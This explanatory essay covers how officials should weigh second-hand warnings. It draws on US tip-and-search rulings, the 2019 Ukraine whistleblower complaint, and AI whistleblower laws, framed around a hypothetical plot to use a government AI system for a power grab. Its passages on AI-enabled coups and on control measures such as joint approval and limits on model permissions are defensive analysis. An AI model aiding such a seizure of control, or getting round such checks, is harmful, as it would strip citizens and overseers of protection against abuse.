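Checking who has access could be more informative. Suppose a leader's private office would have sole control in 60% of plots and in 5% of ordinary projects, perhaps because a temporary account from the installation was never closed. Finding that the office has sole control would have a likelihood ratio of 12 and raise a 1% suspicion to about 11%. That could be enough to justify a short delay or a second approver, but it would not justify an arrest.

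Approvals are the easiest part for a layperson to understand. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that in Australia the officer who holds a statutory power must make any decision that affects a person's rights, and that a department's accountable authority must maintain systems of risk oversight and internal control. A ministry under such rules should be able to name the responsible officer quickly. If it can't, the legislator has found a problem worth fixing even if there is no plot.

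A single legislator usually cannot order these precautions, but a committee that controls the ministry's budget may be able to make payment depend on them. The committee's questions should cover AI systems in several ministries so that they do not single out one contractor.

Keeping the present staff would cost some months of salaries, but it would keep people in place who could refuse an unlawful order. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) asks whether AI systems that control dangerous weapons can permit this kind of disobedience, and questions whether anyone should build such systems at all if allowing it would be too risky.

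### An accusation as a pretext

Someone who wants control of the system could also use the sister's report. A rival of the leader might feed the contractor a false story, which could reach the legislator even if the contractor and his sister were both honest. In the discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one reader suggested that leaders might respond to the danger by putting allies in charge of AI laboratories and acting against people they dislike. Even a real coup attempt can serve as a pretext. Turkey's government dismissed more than 100,000 public employees after the 2016 attempt.

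A purge of the security ministry could also bring about what the sister warned of. It would remove experienced officials who might have refused an unlawful order, and the ministry would need more AI to do their work. The legislator should therefore insist on evidence against each person, and on a hearing before anyone is permanently dismissed.

The ministry's own software may appear to supply that evidence. China's Zero Trust system compared more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism, according to *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* The engineers who run such a system can influence whom it flags. If an alert names the leader's rivals, or the leader himself, someone outside the ministry should compare it with the original bank or travel records.

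The safest precautions take sole control away from the leader without giving it to his accuser. Suppose the leader and the rival each have a 10% chance of abusing sole control of the system. Handing it to the rival would not reduce the risk. If both have to approve every change and their intentions are independent, the chance that both are willing to abuse the system is 1%. Joint control would also let either of them block a legitimate change, so they would need a neutral person to settle disputes. If the rival rejects joint control and demands the whole system at once, that is a reason to look more closely at where the contractor heard his story.

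### Dissent channels in government AI projects

The contractor might never have confided in his sister if he could have raised the matter safely at work. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes safe reporting channels for a possible US government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in all cognitive areas. The proposals draw on expert interviews and on practice in other fields, but no such project has tested them.

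Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a dissent channel that must resolve complaints, since one that only records them puts little pressure on leaders to respond. Her main model is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's process for differing professional opinions, in which a three-person panel reviews each case. Ideally, the panelists have technical expertise and come from outside the complainant's chain of command. The complainant can appeal, and can stay anonymous by having a surrogate present the case. She would also open the channel to contractors and strengthen their legal protection, because fear of retaliation has often kept people from using existing channels.

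She suggests a version of CRITIC for emergencies. The US government set up CRITIC in 1959 to send urgent intelligence to the president and other top officials. In its first year, it cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one, though speed does not make a warning more accurate. It also delivered each message to all its recipients at once, which makes it harder for one recipient to bury a warning.

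Technical staff could also halt a model's training through a single designated colleague. They would have to justify the halt soon afterwards, perhaps within an hour, and longer pauses would need increasingly senior approval. Hastings-Woodhouse recognises that someone could use this power for sabotage while claiming to act for safety. Staff could instead request a pause, and a compliance team would have to review the request quickly, but that could be too slow in a real emergency.

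These channels are better suited to reporting a dangerous model than a disloyal leader, because they send warnings to the project's board and the president, either of whom could be part of the plot. Hastings-Woodhouse lists internal power grabs among the crises the project should plan for. Such a plan could add recipients whom the president can't dismiss, such as senior legislators from both main parties, and let the complainant reject a panel member whom the accused appointed. Her proposal to require a board supermajority for any expansion of a model's permissions would also help, because several people would have to agree before the security ministry could connect its new system to, say, police files.

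The sister could not use a channel reserved for staff and contractors, but her brother could. The legislator's office could explain to her how a surrogate could speak for him, or offer him a confidential interview. Whoever speaks to him should ask what he himself saw on the system and who told him the rest.

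## What the law asks of second-hand information

The sister's call to the legislator's office raises two separate legal questions. One is whether officials may act on what she told them, and the other is whether the law protects her or her brother for disclosing it. Officials may be free to act on a call even when no statute protects the caller. A statute may also protect an employee whose report is far too weak to justify a search.

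### Tips and police searches

American courts have considered in detail what the police may do on a stranger's word. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. To search a home, police usually need a warrant based on *probable cause*, a fair probability of finding evidence of a crime. To stop someone briefly in the street, they need only *reasonable suspicion*, a lower standard. Hearsay can support either, even where a court would not admit it at trial.

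The leading case began with an anonymous letter that reached the police in Bloomingdale, Illinois, on 3 May 1978. The writer claimed that Sue and Lance Gates made their living selling drugs. The writer also claimed that Sue was driving their car to Florida that day to have it loaded with drugs, and that Lance would fly down a few days later to drive it back. A detective found that an "L. Gates" had booked a flight to West Palm Beach for 5 May. Federal agents watched Lance take the flight, go to a motel room registered to Susan Gates, and drive north the next morning with a woman. A judge issued a warrant, and the police found about 350 pounds of marijuana in the car.

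According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Illinois v. Gates* (1983), the letter alone would probably not have been enough, because nothing in it showed that the writer was honest or how he knew. But surveillance showed that he had correctly predicted unusual travel plans, so he had probably learned them from the couple or "someone they trusted", and might well have learned about the drugs the same way. A second-hand report can therefore support a search warrant in the United States if the police have confirmed enough of it.

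The Illinois courts had thrown out the evidence under an older test, which required separate proof that an informant was truthful and that he had a sound basis for his knowledge. The Supreme Court replaced this test with a judgement of all the circumstances, in which strength on one point can make up for weakness on the other. That is sensible for a single witness, but it has a limit when a report passes through several people, because the honesty of the engineer's friend can't make up for a mistake by the engineer.

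The Illinois court had also objected that the police confirmed only innocent facts, since flying to Florida is legal. A CIA officer made much the same objection about Curveball when she said the evidence showed only that he had been to the places he described. The Supreme Court answered that innocent conduct can become suspicious in light of a tip. How suspicious it becomes depends on who else could have predicted it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a truthful writer would get the itinerary right 90% of the time, and a spiteful neighbour who made up the drug allegation would get it right 30% of the time because he had overheard the couple's plans. The correct prediction then has a likelihood ratio of 3. If he would have got it right only 2% of the time, the ratio is 45. The Court admitted that a talkative neighbour or a travel agent could have known the plans, but it did not require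 the police to rule this out.

In October 1995 an anonymous caller told the Miami-Dade police that a young black man in a plaid shirt at a certain bus stop was carrying a gun. Two officers found three young men there and saw no gun or suspicious behavior. They frisked all three and found a gun on the one in the plaid shirt, a 15-year-old whom the courts called J.L. In *Florida v. J.L.* (Ginsburg, 2000), a unanimous Supreme Court held that the search was unlawful. The shirt helped the police find the person the caller meant, but the Court required a tip to be reliable "in its assertion of illegality". A liar at the bus stop could have described the shirt as accurately as an honest witness, so the match barely affected the odds that J.L. had a gun (a likelihood ratio of about 1).

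The tip about J.L. was true, but the Court held that this made no difference because it had to judge the officers by what they knew before the search. People who judge warnings after the event are rarely this disciplined. If a court excused every search that found a gun, it would reward luck, and it would seldom hear from the innocent people whom the police had searched on equally weak tips.

The Court was more lenient in a case that began in 2008, when a woman in California called 911 to report that a pickup truck had run her off the road. Dispatchers in two counties relayed her report to highway patrol officers, with the truck's make, colour, licence plate, direction and location intact. An officer spotted the truck about 18 minutes after the call, followed it for five minutes and stopped it. He and a colleague smelled marijuana and found 30 pounds of it.

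The Court upheld the stop in *Prado Navarette v. California* by five votes to four. Thomas gave three reasons for believing the caller: she claimed to have seen the incident herself, she seemed to have called soon after it, and the authorities can often trace a 911 call. The police confirmed only the truck's description and approximate position, which is hardly more than the officers knew about J.L. The two cases therefore differed mainly in how the caller knew about the reported conduct and how easily the police could have found the caller.

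The majority in *Prado Navarette v. California* called the case a close one. Scalia (2014), dissenting, replied that everyone who saw the truck knew where it was, and that claiming to be an eyewitness is no evidence that the claim is true. He also disputed the inference from one dangerous manoeuvre to drunk driving. He guessed that drunk drivers commit about 0.1% of traffic violations, admitted he had no basis for the figure, and argued that the stop needed a proportion of at least 1 in 20, an unusually precise threshold for a judge to state.

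The justices also disagreed about the five minutes of faultless driving before the stop. Scalia considered it strong evidence that the driver was sober, while Thomas thought a drunk driver might well drive more carefully with a police car behind him. The generals in Ankara faced the same difficulty when they inspected the hangars, because the people inside could see them coming.

The courts treated the California caller as anonymous, although she had apparently given her name on the recording. Neither she nor the dispatcher who took her call attended the hearing, so the prosecution never introduced the recording as evidence. An official who passes on a tip should therefore include the recording and the caller's details, since the tip may not be usable without them.

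### Why a bomb might need less evidence

The Justice Department's *Florida v. J.L.* brief argued that courts should consider how grave and immediate the reported danger is as well as how reliable the tip is. Its examples were a bomb outside a courthouse and an automatic pistol outside a school. The Court refused to make an exception for guns because anyone who wanted to harass a neighbour could have used it to have him searched, and police would soon have asked for the same exception for drugs.

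But the official summary of the U.S. Supreme Court's *Florida v. J.L.* (2000) records that the justices declined to "speculate" about whether a danger such as a bomb might justify a search without a showing that the tip was reliable. The case involved a handgun, so they did not need to settle that question. The majority in the California case did not settle it either, because they found the caller reliable enough.

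The action threshold provides a strong argument for an exception. A search does the same harm to an innocent person whether the caller mentioned a pistol or a bomb, but a missed bomb could kill hundreds. If searching an innocent person does 1 unit of harm, and a justified search prevents 10 units for a pistol and 1,000 for a bomb, the threshold falls from about 9% for the pistol to 0.1% for the bomb. But with such an exception, as with the one percent doctrine, a hoaxer could get someone searched just by saying "bomb".

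Lower courts soon stretched the remark. Snow, in *Danger Danger Dicta*, describes "sharp disagreement" among them after 2000, with many citing the remark to uphold traffic stops based on anonymous tips about drunk or dangerous driving. Wilson, in *Since When Is Dicta Enough to Trump Fourth Amendment Rights?*, objects to a federal appeals court's approval of a search after an anonymous report of arguing and gunshots at an address, which the court considered a serious threat to life. She fears that such exceptions would leave little of the general rule. Her fear is reasonable, because almost any crime worth reporting can be described as a danger to life. An exception would be easier to limit if it covered only dangers that could kill many people before the police could check the report, and allowed only the least intrusive search that would find the danger.

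Florida's courts have also considered the harm a search does. In *K.P. v. State*, an appeals court upheld a search based on a weak anonymous tip that a high-school student might have a gun. It reasoned that students expect less privacy at school and that the state has a greater interest in protecting the children gathered there. Weaker evidence can therefore justify a search at school, because the search does less harm and a missed gun could be more dangerous.

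These cases limit searches and stops, but they leave officials free to make many less intrusive checks. The officers in Miami could have watched J.L. or spoken to him without any suspicion. Regulators have even more freedom. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court held that an agency may demand reports from a company merely because it suspects a violation, or because it wants assurance that there is none. The agency still needs legal authority over the subject, and its demand must be relevant and not too broad. An American regulator with that authority could therefore ask for the record of the safety test on the friend's F6 call alone, though she could not search the home of the engineer's manager. If the record listed a test with the odd name the friend had repeated, the match would support the friend's report, as the couple's itinerary supported the tip about them. If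 the company had already announced the Friday release, the friend's mention of that date would add little, like the tipster's mention of J.L.'s plaid shirt.

### The complaint about President Trump's call

On 12 August 2019 a member of the US intelligence community filed a complaint that President Trump was using his office to seek help from Ukraine in the 2020 election. It mainly concerned a phone call on 25 July in which Trump allegedly pressed Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, to investigate Trump's rival Joe Biden. The complainant had not been on the call. He wrote that he was "not a direct witness to most of the events described", and that more than half a dozen officials had told him about them over four months.

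The complaint's author handled second-hand information more carefully than most people who report it. He said that several White House officials with direct knowledge of the call had described it to him, and that in almost all cases several officials had told him consistent stories. He separated what officials had told him from what newspapers had reported, and admitted when he did not know how someone had learned a fact. About a dozen people had apparently listened in on the private call, so readers knew where to look for witnesses. But he did not name his informants in the public version, so readers could not tell whether some of them had discussed their accounts with each other.

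The law gave Michael Atkinson, the intelligence community's inspector general, 14 days to decide whether the complaint "appears credible". He found that it did. His office had established that the complainant had authorised access to the information and his sources, knew the subject well and had direct knowledge of some of the alleged conduct. A preliminary review produced other information that supported the complaint. Atkinson also found some signs that the complainant was politically biased in favour of a rival candidate, but concluded that they did not change his finding. He did not request the White House's record of the call because he expected it to take too long to get and thought he could decide without it.

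This was a proportionate use of second-hand evidence, because a finding of apparent credibility only required the director of national intelligence to send the complaint to the congressional intelligence committees within seven days. The committees could then obtain the record and question the people who had been on the call. Joseph Maguire, the acting director, initially withheld the complaint because Justice Department lawyers advised him that a president's conduct did not meet the statute's definition of an "urgent concern". Their objection did not concern hearsay.

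Hearsay became the main public objection in late September, when The Federalist, a conservative magazine, reported that the inspector general's office had removed a requirement of first-hand knowledge from its complaint form. The old form, in use since May 2018, did have a guidance note stating that the office needed reliable first-hand information to find a complaint credible and could not forward one based on second-hand knowledge. But the statute contains no such requirement, and the form itself had a box for people who had heard about events from other employees. The complainant had used the old form and ticked both that box and the one for direct knowledge. Atkinson's office said that it had revised the guidance, which could be misread as barring second-hand complaints.

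The note confused the evidence needed to file a complaint with the evidence needed to find it credible. An inspector general can gather the latter himself by interviewing the people who were present. If he turned away everyone who had only heard about a secret meeting, he would often have to wait for a participant to report himself and his colleagues.

The White House published its record of the call on 25 September, and later witnesses filled in much of the rest:

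| Claim in the complaint | Later evidence |
|---|---|
| Trump asked Zelensky to look into the Bidens and to deal with Rudy Giuliani, Trump's lawyer | Confirmed by the White House record and by officials who had listened |
| Officials moved the record to a system for highly classified material | Confirmed, but one official testified that he was told this was a mistake, while the complainant had heard that it was meant to hide the call |
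| Trump had suspended military aid to Ukraine | Confirmed; Congress's audit office found the suspension unlawful in January 2020 |
| A State Department official, Ulrich Brechbuhl, was on the call | Denied by the State Department |

Trump's reasons for holding back the aid remained disputed. Gordon Sondland, the ambassador to the European Union, testified that he had come to presume the aid depended on Ukraine announcing the investigations. Trump said he was concerned about corruption and about how little European countries were paying, and Zelensky denied that Trump had pressed him. The House of Representatives impeached Trump in December 2019, and the Senate acquitted him in February 2020. The senators were deciding whether to remove a president, so the acquittal is weak evidence of whether the second-hand complaint described the telephone call accurately.

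### The rules for AI companies

The intelligence complainant belonged to a group that Congress had already covered, while protection for staff of AI companies is newer and less consistent. California's SB 53 applies to frontier developers. The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced with bipartisan support in May 2025, is still a bill and will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

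| | SB 53 | EU directive and AI Act | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People covered | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Anyone who learned of a breach through work, including former staff, job applicants and shareholders | Current and former employees and independent contractors |
| Belief required | Reasonable cause to believe that the information shows a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act | Reasonable grounds to believe that the information was true when reported and within the directive's scope | Reasonable belief that there is a violation of federal law, a serious unaddressed danger or a security lapse |
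| Relayed knowledge | Not excluded | Reasonable suspicions count, but not "unsubstantiated rumours and hearsay" | Not excluded |
| Contractor | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Friend or relative | Not covered | Not as a reporter, but covered against retaliation at work over a connected person's report | Not covered |

None of the three requires an employee to have seen the danger herself. If a colleague on the release team shows the engineer a schedule without the required test, she may well have reasonable cause to believe him. An unexplained remark in the canteen would probably not be enough. The phrase about rumours comes from the directive's preamble, and "unsubstantiated" seems to qualify both nouns, so a detailed account from a colleague with access should still count. National courts will have to decide how much substantiation is enough. Under the directive, the reporter's motives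 do not affect whether she is protected, although an official may still consider them when judging the report.

SB 53's special protections cover only employees responsible for safety risks, which may not include the engineer, since she works on releases. California's general whistleblower law would still protect her if she had reasonable cause to believe that the company was breaking a law and told a government agency. But both statutes fit poorly with a warning on Wednesday about Friday's release, because the company may not have broken any law yet. She would have to argue that its present conduct already posed the required danger. The EU directive addresses this case directly, since it covers breaches that are "very likely to occur".

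The EU's AI Office opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. People with a professional connection to a model's developer can use it anonymously, in any official EU language, and receive follow-up questions through a secure inbox. This is especially useful for second-hand reports, because the office can ask anonymous senders how they got their information. For the tool's first eight months, however, the EU's Whistleblower Directive did not yet protect people who reported breaches of the AI Act. An engineer in San Francisco can write to the office, but she would probably struggle to enforce European employment protections against an American employer.

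Her protection under all these rules also depends on whom she tells. SB 53 protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, her managers and certain colleagues who can investigate or correct the problem. The bill lists similar recipients and adds Congress. Neither list includes the press, so the staff who spoke to Axios in November could not rely on either. The directive protects public disclosure only in certain cases, such as when earlier reports led to no adequate action or the danger is imminent.

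Neither list includes a friend, so the engineer takes a risk by confiding in hers, even if everything she tells him is true and he calls the right office. The friend has a little more protection than she does. A 2016 federal law shields any individual from liability for revealing a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. It covers his call to the regulator but not her conversation with him. The regulator should therefore tell the friend how the engineer can report directly, and should avoid revealing to the company that anyone has called. Once the engineer reports to a listed recipient herself, she has a much better claim to protection, and the regulator has a report that hasn't passed through the friend.

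### Company policies and the Right to Warn

Some of these rules respond to demands that AI company staff made in 2024. That May, the news site Vox reported that under OpenAI's exit agreements, departing employees could lose shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. OpenAI apologised and said it would not enforce those terms. On 4 June, 13 current and former employees, 11 from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of them signed anonymously.

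"A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", a 2024 open letter, pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect reports of illegal conduct, whereas many of the dangers it described were not yet illegal. It asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and to set up an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent expert body. It also asked them not to retaliate against staff who went public after other channels had failed. That last request is the hardest to grant, since the employee would decide whether the channels had failed and which secrets the public needed to hear. The request would be more reasonable if the independent body had to answer within a fixed time, because the employee could then easily prove that it had not.

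In October 2024, OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns, with an anonymous hotline for staff, and Anthropic's revised safety policy promised a way for staff to report breaches of that policy anonymously. SB 53 has since made such a channel compulsory for the largest developers. They must send monthly updates to the person who made the report and inform their officers and directors every quarter, but they need not inform an officer or director whom the report accuses. Under a rule like this, Mira Murati could have reported her concerns about Sam Altman to OpenAI's board without going through Ilya Sutskever, if they were about dangers or violations that the law covers. Most of what she described was bad management, which the law does not cover.

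### What thirty whistleblowers can show

Legislators who design such laws have little data on who blows the whistle. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 whistleblowers chosen at random from public lists of notable ones. The cases span 1978 to 2020 and 15 industries. At least 90% of the whistleblowers worked for the organisation they accused, and at least 90% knew the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation. At least 87% seem to have acted partly for moral reasons, and at least a third had a grudge.

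All 30 were successful whistleblowers, so the figure for grudges shows that someone with a grudge can still make a sound report. An official should not close a case just because the person reporting has a grudge. But the sample doesn't show whether grudges are more or less common among people whose reports are false.

The same limit applies to the figure for insiders. Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample contains only people who succeeded and that it favours famous cases. To learn how reliable insiders' tips are, a researcher would also need to know how many of them proved false. Suppose that insiders sent 1,000 tips, of which 27 led to famous successes, and outsiders sent 10, of which 3 did. Insiders would make up 90% of the famous cases, yet an outsider's tip would have been about 11 times as likely to succeed. If insiders had instead sent 100 tips and outsiders 1,000, the same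 30 successes would mean that an insider's tip was 90 times as likely to succeed.

The sample also favors famous cases. Only 13% of the whistleblowers sought anonymity, but Beri and Baker think the true share is higher because reporters prefer stories that name the whistleblower. Intermediaries may be missing for a similar reason, since if a friend's call leads investigators to an engineer, newspapers will write about the engineer.

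The two people in the sample who were certainly outsiders had gathered or analysed evidence themselves, unlike the friend, who is an intermediary. Harry Markopolos, who worked for a rival investment firm, analysed Bernard Madoff's reported returns and concluded that they were impossible. Erin Brockovich, a law clerk, noticed medical records in a property file and investigated a polluted water supply. The study therefore offers almost no evidence about people who repeat what an insider told them.

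The complete files of a whistleblower office would be a better source. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year and paid awards to 47 people. Awards require a large penalty and often come years after the tip, so the ratio of awards to tips does not measure how many tips were useful. The SEC found that 62% of whistleblowers were insiders, a much lower share than among the famous cases. If an AI office recorded how each sender knew and what investigators later found, it could estimate within a few years how much less reliable relayed tips are.

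### Whether to protect outsiders

The best reason to protect outsiders is that an insider may be willing to talk only to a friend or relative. If a plot needs only five people, there may be no other warning. A company might also retaliate against outsiders who speak up by dismissing a relative who also works there, ending a consultant's contract, or suing a friend. California's general whistleblower law already forbids employers from punishing an employee because a family member reported the company, and the EU directive offers similar protection to colleagues and relatives.

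The SEC's programme is also a precedent for treating outsiders as useful sources. It accepts original information that a person learned in business or social life, so a friend who heard about a fraud over dinner could in principle earn 10% to 30% of the penalty.

Opponents of paying for tips have a good argument about volume. Beri and Baker cite estimates that the SEC has only 30 to 50 people to sift its tips, which comes to 500 to 830 tips per person each year. An AI office that paid outsiders would attract rumours, guesses and reports written by chatbots, and its staff could miss the engineer's message among them. Rewards would also give the engineer and her friend a reason to send the same story twice and present it as two sources. In response to a similar worry, Beri and Baker argue that false tips do little harm to compliance if they seldom lead to penalties. That is true of companies'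 incentives, but staff still have to read the tips.

Companies also object that if the law protected employees who confided in any friend, confidential designs and details of security flaws could spread far beyond the people able to judge them. Managers might then tell fewer employees about each release, leaving fewer witnesses to a real safety bypass.

Most of these objections apply to rewards, or to protection for telling just anyone. They are much weaker against protecting an honest report to an official. A legislature could forbid retaliation and lawsuits against anyone who has reasonable grounds to believe information and passes it on in confidence to a listed authority, and keep rewards for people who supply original evidence. It could also protect an employee who names a friend or lawyer in advance to report for her, as long as that person contacts only a listed authority. This second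 protection would have covered the engineer if she had asked her friend to call the regulator, but not if she had only been complaining about work.
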